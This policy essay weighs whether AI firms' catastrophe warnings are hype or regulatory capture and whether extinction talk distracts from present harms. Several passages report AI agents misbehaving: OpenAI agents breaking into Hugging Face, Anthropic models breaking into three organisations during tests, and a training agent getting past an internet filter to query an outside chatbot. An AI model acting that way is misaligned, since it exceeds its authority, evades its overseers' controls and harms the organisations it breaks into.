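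Warnings that promote the technology they criticize are usually called "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined in a 2021 essay. Vinsel mainly criticized journalists and academics who accept a company's boasts and turn them into warnings. Vice applied the term to talk of an AI that fires nuclear missiles or turns everyone into paperclips, and admitted that its own technology reporters were fond of such stories. The critics Vinsel described spread hype unintentionally, whereas AI companies are usually accused of doing so on purpose. That accusation needs more evidence, because a company can benefit from saying something it believes.

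If warnings are marketing, they should cluster around fundraising, stress the product's power more than its faults, and stop when they start to cost the company money. The timing sometimes fits. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic published a post suggesting that the world might benefit from a slowdown in AI development, provided the company's global peers agreed. Anthropic was worth $965 billion at the time and went public that autumn at about $1.5 trillion. But Amodei warns about AI so often that one of his warnings would probably have come near the filing anyway.

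The warnings also overlap with the sales pitch. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion market while its chief executive called for a slower pace. A market that size is plausible only if AI can take over a large part of the world's paid work, a prospect that also frightens people.

The best historical case for the hype argument is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the full version for fear of misuse, and many researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning had delayed the full release by nine months, but OpenAI wasn't selling the model, and the warning had brought the company a great deal of attention.

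By 2026 such warnings had become riskier for the companies that made them. In June, Washington forced a shutdown that kept Anthropic's newest models off the market for nearly three weeks. The stated reason was foreign access, but Anthropic had spent years telling officials that its models could help terrorists, and officials appear to have believed it. Voters have also grown hostile to AI, and frightened voters elect politicians who promise to restrict it. Anthropic has kept issuing warnings throughout, which is hard to explain if they are only advertisements.

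The benefit is clearest in recruitment, and Amodei describes it openly. In his essay of 30 November 2026, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, because those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic's reputation for caution therefore brings it talent and puts pressure on competitors to copy it. A selfish company and a sincere one would both behave this way, so we can't infer the motive from the behaviour.

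### Rules that competitors can't afford

The capture argument is about competition:

1. Testing, audits and security rules cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one.
2. Large companies can pay. Start-ups and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often can't.
3. Officials depend on the large companies for expertise, so those companies influence the details of the rules.
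4. Fear of catastrophe makes officials willing to pass rules quickly.
5. So warnings of catastrophe help the leading companies shut out their competitors.

This is a form of regulatory capture, in which regulation ends up serving the firms it is meant to restrain. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion and half of revenue for a start-up with $10 million. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* applies this reasoning to three of Amodei's positions, arguing that restrictions on open models would push business customers towards paid services like Anthropic's, that complicated safety rules would suit a firm with the staff to follow them, and that export controls on chips would hold back foreign competitors. The 2026 analysis in *Law Proofing the Future* gives a reason to take the third premise seriously, which is that lawmakers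 who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, and the dominant companies have a stake in the outcome.

David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, made the best-known version of the accusation in October 2025, when he said Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to Freedom Bunker, he had said that May that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries, but that companies were hyping them beyond the evidence and there must be an agenda behind it. In August 2026 he attacked a proposed testing body, modelled on the organisation that polices American stockbrokers, as "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected models to wait in line for approval while China caught up.

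Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation. That is true, but it doesn't answer the charge that such rules can favor established companies. Two companies make most of the world's large airliners, and both have done well under strict safety rules that a newcomer would find very hard to meet.

Matt Stoller, an anti-monopoly writer, made a left-wing version of this argument in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (September 2026). He accuses AI executives of engineering a "slow-motion panic" shortly before share sales that would make many of their staff very rich. He concedes that the technology is improving and that some dangerous things have happened. His main complaint is that the companies building AI are also asking to decide how the public governs it.

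Sacks and Stoller both fear that the industry will write its own rules, but they expect different harms and want opposite remedies. The same bill could therefore prove one of them right and the other wrong. Sacks, a venture capitalist who invests in start-ups, thinks the rules would be too heavy for them and wants fewer rules. Stoller thinks the rules would be too lenient on the largest companies and wants the government to impose its own.

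### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle offered a model that doesn't require anyone to be lying. He had noticed that both Baptists and bootleggers supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists did so on religious grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, did so because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass laws that bootleggers profited from, and the two groups never had to meet or agree on anything.

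Marc Andreessen, who later helped pay for the super PACs that oppose AI regulation, applied the model to AI in a 2023 essay. He cast the people who sincerely fear catastrophe as the Baptists and the chief executives who stand to profit from regulation as the bootleggers. The Dossier similarly divides doomers into hard-liners and corporate leaders. Although it is hostile to doomers, it says that most of them are sincere, which makes Yandle's model a better fit than a conspiracy.

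The model works only if both groups want the same rule. The hard-liners want to halt the development of superintelligence. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop superintelligence first. A halt would ruin any AI company, so no bootlegger would support it. The two groups can agree only on something milder, such as mandatory testing, and the question is then what the companies do when an actual bill of that kind is introduced.

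### What the companies did about real bills

Altman's testimony in May 2023 is the strongest evidence for the capture argument. He asked the Senate for an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Licensing is a standard way to keep out competitors, and OpenAI was then well ahead of the others. He said the rules should spare small companies and open-source projects, but a request for licensing from the leading company was bound to raise suspicion.

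OpenAI's lobbying went in the other direction. A month after the hearing, Time magazine published a 2022 paper in which the company had urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic harm. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate hearing that having to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". Its president then put $25 million into the campaign against strict state laws. The company did not call for mandatory national rules until September 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

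A company that wanted a licence to protect its lead should have kept asking for one. Someone who believes the capture argument could answer that OpenAI lost interest once competitors had caught up, which may be partly right. A simpler explanation is that asking for licensing in 2023 carried little risk for OpenAI because Congress was nowhere near passing it, while SB 1047 was close to becoming law.

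SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it spared almost every start-up. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although they would have been its natural supporters if they had wanted safety rules as a barrier to competition. Anthropic asked for changes and got many of them, and Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill although he owned an AI company, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in its favour.

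A year later, the companies split similarly over SB 53, the milder bill that Newsom signed. Anthropic endorsed it, while Meta and OpenAI lobbied against it. The bill's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic points to such exemptions for smaller developers when it denies the charge of capture. In 2024 Anthropic was also much smaller than the three companies that opposed SB 1047, so the same compliance cost would have taken a larger share of its revenue.

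*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, but it says technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades and have more often exploited existing rules. It says the greater concern is pressure on a regulator from other groups that AI threatens, such as universities, lawyers, healthcare and the media.

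Besides fear or profit, a company can want regulation because it prefers a predictable regulator to an unpredictable president, even if it has no wish to harm competitors. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a testing body run by technical experts, with tests that would be voluntary at first and later compulsory for any model sold in the United States. According to a briefing on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, large companies may come to like the idea because they want clear rules after the government's improvised treatment of one of Anthropic's models.

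### What experts mean by capture

Researchers who study capture in AI policy mostly have a different worry from Sacks's. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about US regulation of general-purpose AI. They asked which policy outcomes would amount to capture and how companies might bring them about, then counted how many interviewees mentioned each channel of influence.

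| Channel of influence | Experts who raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
| Officials' deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts were mainly concerned that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Warnings of extinction could contribute to that last outcome if they draw attention away from present harms. Heavy rules that crush start-ups were not among the experts' main concerns.

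The study is small, and it counts how many people mentioned a channel, which is weak evidence of how often companies use it or whether it works. It also came out in 2024, before most of the current evidence. Wei held a fellowship at RAND, an Open Philanthropy grantee, so a suspicious reader could place the study in the network that Sacks attacks. The method doesn't show whether this connection affected the answers.

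Critics with no ties to the AI safety community reached a compatible result. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms. Companies and governments most often justified them by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Leading AI companies have used these three arguments against regulation far more successfully than they have used the fear of extinction.

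### Anthropic's own bill

Anthropic was the one large developer that kept supporting safety laws, so the capture argument depends heavily on what Anthropic wants in them. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The loudest complaints came from safety advocates, who thought the bill was too weak.

According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the Commerce Department block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

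The obvious comparison is with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. The table compares the two with the principles in Amodei's November essay.

| | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) | Amodei's essay (30 November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Must meet official standards | Certify themselves and register with the Commerce Department | Government agencies, or third parties they license |
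| Stopping a dangerous model | Emergency power to shut it down | Commerce must persuade a federal court | Government may block training or release, under a defined process |
| State laws on advanced AI | Mostly overridden | Mostly overridden, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk | States free to go further in most areas |

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The bill would override state laws including New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that a court would have to consider the harm to the developer of blocking a model, but would not be instructed to consider the harm of letting it run. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its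 own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the company had written in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law.

The rules on evaluators are a poor way to keep out competitors. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors who certify themselves would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. Start-ups could afford such audits too. A company trying to drive up its smaller competitors' costs would want auditors to be scarce, strict and expensive. The draft is much better evidence for the kind of capture Wei's interviewees feared, in which an industry gets a weak law that blocks a stronger one.

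Sacks instead objected to the draft's definition of a frontier system as any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said this was about a hundredth of what the leading models use. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he had conceded in October that some of the ideas could be reasonable if they covered only true frontier companies. In November he went further, saying that a start-up that adapts an open-weight model of that size "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime", according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*.

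This is the strongest remaining part of the capture argument. Computing power gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more companies each year, and 10^25 is a tenth of the threshold in SB 53, which Anthropic had supported. But Anthropic didn't invent the number, which the EU's AI Act uses to identify the models that need the closest supervision. Sacks's word "presumably" also shows that the claim about start-ups is his own reading of the text. Congress could fix the problem by raising the threshold or exempting companies with small revenues, and a firm's response to such an amendment would show fairly clearly why it had wanted the threshold.

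Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a weak shutdown power. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend models in June. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Bullock, who called the draft bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had offered. Bullock pointed out that the powers it weakened were the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he disliked. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it feared the government failing to enforce them against everyone. If so, Anthropic's interest in protecting itself from the government shaped the draft.

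Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft bill as a translation of the company's published proposals into legal language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that federal law should override state law only in narrow, "even scalpel-like" ways. Cimino promised to rewrite that part of the draft to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and require companies to be able to shut a model down.

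In an essay six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked for much more than was in the draft, including a 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a powerful new model to help build the next one. Sacks replied, "Is Dario unaware of what his own lobbyists have been pushing for?" The question was fair, whatever the merits of the rest of his case. Either the company's lobbyists had been asking for less than its chief executive believed necessary, or he had raised his demands after the backlash.

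Other critics doubt that the auditors would be independent. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that Anthropic, its investors and its friends control the institutions that would supply them. This exaggerates their control, but the field is small, and many of its evaluators come from the same circle of funders, colleagues and housemates as Anthropic's founders. A law that relied on these evaluators would therefore need strict rules on conflicts of interest. The self-certification in the October draft would have made this problem worse.

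Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. This is close to what Amodei's essay recommends and far from what his company's draft proposed. Whether Anthropic spends money and political favours on Trahan's version will be better evidence of what it wants than the essay or the draft.

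### Pledges and pauses

A company's actions can be better evidence of sincerity than its words, but only if an insincere company would have acted differently. By that standard, the companies' actions in 2026 are mixed evidence.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, the most concrete commitment any large developer had made. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The original pledge had been valuable because it applied even when stopping was expensive. Under the new condition, the company could drop its caution whenever a race was close, which is when safety advocates most want it.

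The change fits both the theory that the pledge was always for show and the argument Anthropic's founders have made since 2021, that a careful company does no good by falling behind. Even people who think the founders are sincere can find that argument alarming, because it would excuse backing away from almost any commitment.

Anthropic did stop some work later that year, though no pledge required it to. Its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a halt to outside cyber evaluations and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. That followed the disclosure that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην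 εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the company wanted to protect the model better from theft and improve its alignment, and was not responding to a security incident. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to follow.

A six-week delay is significant in this industry, but nobody outside the company can check what the schedule would otherwise have been. Anthropic also plans to try a waiting period of only 14 days before it uses a new model in research on later ones, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. A company that fears competitors has a reason to accept a long wait only if they must wait too. This is the standard argument for regulation, but a company could also make it to look careful without giving up much.

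Mowshowitz credits Anthropic and OpenAI with letting in outside evaluators, but says the companies aren't giving them the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also says Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy SB 53 and kept another as its real policy.

OpenAI paused work on its models after its agents had already done damage. It paused some training in August because of the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. News broke a week later that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.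 Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

A purely selfish company might have done the same, since selling an agent that exceeds its authority could lead to lawsuits. The episode is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI acted on conscience, but it does count against the hype argument. GPT-6.1 Astra was bad at following instructions, which would put off business customers, whereas GPT-2 was supposedly too capable to release, which made it sound impressive. Altman also said in September that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public at that moment, an odd thing to say while trying to excite investors.

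### What a motive can show

Yudkowsky's institute was working on the dangers of AI by 2005, ten years before OpenAI was founded and sixteen before Anthropic was, so the argument was not invented to sell chatbots. Companies could still have found it useful later, and Altman's 2015 emails show that it was useful to him from the start, as a reason for someone other than Google to build AGI.

Many of the people who warn of catastrophe also have nothing to gain from the sale of AI, and some have given up jobs or risked money to speak. Hinton left Google, Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth, and Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested. In October 2026 Bengio told people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies, which does not help those companies market themselves. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, objects that Coxon's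 protest was less spontaneous than it looked, because a communications firm was seeking interviews for him. The organised publicity shows that he wanted to be heard, but it isn't evidence that he expected to profit.

Wilcox has a stronger point about money. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, also funds much of the AI safety community and helps to fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters in major newsrooms. A critic could say that these supposedly independent voices aren't independent. The October leak is some evidence against this, because Transformer, which gets most of its money from the foundation that advises Moskovitz, published one of the harshest attacks on Anthropic's bill. The shared funding may still affect which subjects people find interesting, which is harder to detect than obedience to a funder.

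A company's motive for issuing a warning doesn't settle whether the warning is true. In the 1980s the chemical company DuPont, the largest maker of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, came out in favour of international limits on them. It had been working on substitutes that it could sell. Historians still argue about how much this influenced the company, but the damage to the ozone layer was real either way.

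A company's motives affect how much weight its warnings deserve. If a company would issue a warning 80% of the time when the danger is real and 40% of the time when it isn't, then by Bayes' theorem the warning doubles the odds of danger, raising a 20% estimate to about 33%. If the company would issue the warning equally often in both cases, the estimate should stay at 20%. The hype argument can therefore, at most, justify disregarding the companies' warnings. It can't lower the estimate below where it started, and it doesn't weaken the arguments of people who don't sell AI or the evidence from incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

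Reassurances about AI call for the same skepticism as warnings. Investors in start-ups and makers of open models would lose money under strict safety rules, so they have a reason to call the danger exaggerated whether or not it is. Sacks is a venture capitalist, Andreessen has paid for campaigns against regulation, and LeCun worked for Meta during the years when he was the best-known scientist to dismiss the risk. A commercial interest does not refute their arguments or Amodei's.

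## Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Members of the AI ethics community argue that even sincere warnings of extinction use up attention, money and legislative time that people harmed by today's AI systems need. These harms are well documented. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis programs misclassified the sex of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The following year, researchers showed that an algorithm used in American health care referred too few Black patients for extra help. Critics also point to police surveillance, poorly paid work behind AI products, and the electricity and water that data centres consume. Some argue that the fear of extinction comes with a worldview that undervalues people who are alive now.

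### The charge of distraction

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive.

Some of those warning of extinction had invited this response. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, recalls that Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was asked that year about present dangers such as biometric surveillance. He answered that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton told Rolling Stone that being replaced by digital intelligence was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Both men were ranking dangers by size, which doesn't settle where to spend the next dollar. If people know how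 to fix a biased algorithm and nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the money may do more good on the smaller problem. Effective altruists accept this reasoning when they weigh how tractable a problem is.

Lennard (2026) revived the argument in The Intercept two days after Amodei called for a slower pace. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* set aside what the executives believe and called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and support for classroom AI bans were growing in both parties. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, which explains the timing at least as well. Data centres also remained a prominent issue in the November elections despite the warnings.

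*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that the argument that talk of extinction crowds out present harms is weakest in its claims about cause and effect. Critics say that such talk increases investment in AI and gives technology executives a larger public role, among other effects, and that these draw effort away from present harms. For each effect, the paper examines whether it happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. A simpler explanation for the investment, it suggests, is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the growth of AI then increased the fear. It accepts that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from current harms.

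### TESCREAL

The second charge concerns the beliefs behind the warnings. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, complains that officials take it as fact that AI will change the world but find the ideas behind that claim too strange to discuss. Those ideas include uploading human minds to computers and building a "worthy successor" to humanity. She calls them the "cult of AI" and says she ignored them until 2025, when she concluded that "the kooks are now in power".

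Her account uses the acronym TESCREAL, which the philosopher Émile Torres coined while working with Gebru in late 2022. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an early libertarian form of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to cause an abrupt break in history, and modern cosmists want intelligence to spread through the universe. In a 2024 paper in First Monday, Gebru and Torres argue that the seven ideologies overlap so much, and share so many founders, that they form one bundle.

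Torres, in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, defends the term mainly as history, and much of the evidence is personal connections. Yudkowsky and Ray Kurzweil, both active Extropians, founded the Singularity Summit with Peter Thiel, and the conference helped DeepMind get its first funding. Yudkowsky's institute employed Ben Goertzel, the founder of modern cosmism. Goertzel popularised the term "AGI", which he got from Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind. Bostrom's institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Musk called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". Torres argues that a full explanation of the race to superintelligence must mention all seven ideologies.

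The most serious accusation concerns eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock. In the early twentieth century, eugenicists tried to control who had children, and governments sterilised people by force. Gebru and Torres regard transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics that would use technology to engineer better people. One link they cite is the biologist Julian Huxley, who helped popularise the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They also argue that the bundle inherited the eugenicists' ideas about IQ. Critics have also found uglier material, including a racist email Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, for which he apologised in 2023.

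The history is the strongest part of the case, and the early mailing lists and Thiel's investment in DeepMind support it. But these connections are better evidence of who influenced whom than of what people in the movement now believe.

Many people the acronym covers don't recognise themselves in it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said, "I've never in my life met a cosmist". Others point out that critics group Yudkowsky with Andreessen, although Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of superintelligence and Andreessen thinks delaying AI will cost lives. Torres replies that such disagreements are variations on one vision, and illustrates this with an imaginary party in Silicon Valley. One guest wants to halt AI research until machines share human values, and another would be happy for machines to replace people, but all the guests want posthuman beings to spread through the universe.

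The reply works for the guests at the party, but it narrows the category of TESCREALists to people who think we ought to create a posthuman species. Torres admits that Gebru may see this differently. An effective altruist who pays for malaria nets and worries that AI will kill the people now alive wouldn't qualify. Torres also claims that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, including people who don't use the word. That is very hard to test, because never mentioning transhumanism then doesn't count as evidence against being a transhumanist. Jasmine Sun's interviews also suggest that wanting to hand the world over to machines is rare.

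The argument for catastrophe does not depend on a posthuman future. None of Carlsmith's six premises involves one, and a person can worry about extinction without valuing unborn generations. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive today is an expected loss of about 80 million lives. A longtermist and a critic of longtermism could agree on whether 1% is a reasonable figure, because that is a question about AI.

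An idea's origins don't make it false either. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed correlation and regression, which researchers now use to measure racial discrimination. But an idea's origins are a good reason to look for assumptions that came with it. One candidate is the belief that intelligence is a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing. If intelligence is instead a loose collection of skills, some stories about superintelligence become less plausible. Carlsmith's version partly avoids this problem because he lists the specific abilities that would matter.

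### Testing people's concern

The most direct test of the distraction argument is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, so they couldn't pick a hypothesis to suit the results.

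Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the writing would be similar across subjects. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

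The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating. The values in the last column are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat those below 0.05 as statistically significant.

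| Rating | Study | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | February | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
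| | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. They didn't reliably reduce concern about immediate harms, and in February they raised it a little. That concern fell by 0.42 points in May, the only result that supports the critics, but the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. In June, with a larger American sample, the effect was slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero. People in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

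The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from the experiment that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

Her caution is justified, because the experiment asked people to rate risks, and a person can raise the ratings for both bias and extinction at once. A Senate committee with time for only ten hearings a year might have to cut its hearings on discrimination from eight to four to make room for catastrophe, even if every senator cared about discrimination as much as before. The first two studies also asked participants to rank risks, which does force a choice, but the published test of the distraction hypothesis relies on the ratings.

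The participants were also members of the public who read five headlines and answered immediately, whereas the critics worry mainly about years of exposure among officials, donors and editors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the result counts against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

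### Where the researchers went

Academic papers are some evidence about institutions, because researchers have limited time and conferences accept a limited number of papers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords followed by a language model to pick out the 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. By their keyword count, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and only 609 mixed the two.

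They then mapped which authors had written papers together. About 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same camp. Of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were within five co-authorships of each other, compared with the 21.5% expected if the camp labels had been random.

The split is therefore real, but some of their other results make it look deeper than it is. They stress that contact between the camps depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps. But the figure was 52.9% with random labels, so most of that concentration arises because a few prolific authors connect much of any such network. Also, 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

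A split between safety and ethics researchers doesn't show that one field has taken anything from the other, since both can grow while ignoring each other. Silva found roughly this in 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), while ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed at about 5% to 7% of the total. At the mainstream machine-learning and language conferences, however, ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers by 2025, so the critics may be right about the most prestigious venues. Nobody can observe how fast ethics research would have grown if safety research had stayed small.

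Little of the growth in safety research was about extinction. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or controlling hostile systems. Nearly three-quarters concerned interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The figure of 28 is low partly because conference proceedings miss the work that safety researchers post on LessWrong or release without peer review.

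An earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), found much the same in 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers published up to November 2023. The problem these papers addressed most often was noisy or unusual data, which can make today's systems fail. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that people who reject predictions of extinction will reject safety measures in general if they think the field is only about extinction.

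But research on current systems doesn't necessarily address the people those systems harm. Silva found that 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva had defined social bias as mainly an ethics topic, so some of this difference follows from the definition. Silva avoided this problem in a separate check that looked only at the words used to describe racial harm. Of 254 papers focused on race, three used the language of safety. Even papers showing that toxicity filters work badly for speakers of African American English presented this as an ethics problem, though the filters are a safety measure. A language model did most of the sorting from titles and abstracts, so the study would miss discussions of race that appeared only in the body of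 a paper.

Silva's results support a different criticism from Nature's. Research on discrimination continued, but the term "safety" came to exclude it. This matters once companies and governments write rules about safety. Most leading developers' safety frameworks specify what the company will do if a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Silva reports that most have no equivalent trigger for a model that treats racial groups unequally. The exceptions are Nvidia, which sends cases of unlawful discrimination at scale to an ethics committee, and Cohere, whose framework covers discriminatory outcomes.

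### Budgets and laws

The claim about money can't be settled without knowing what funders gave before and after the warnings of 2023, and what they would have given without them. Only part of this is on record. In August 2023, a few months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from about $114,000 a year under its 2021 grant. Ford's grants to Gebru's research institute rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, but gave no timetable.

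These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but they come from only a handful of donors. Foundations also plan grants months ahead, so a slower shift could have followed. AI safety still had far more private funding. But if Moskovitz and Tuna had never taken up AI, their money would more likely have gone to other effective altruist causes, such as pandemics or malaria, than to research on biased algorithms.

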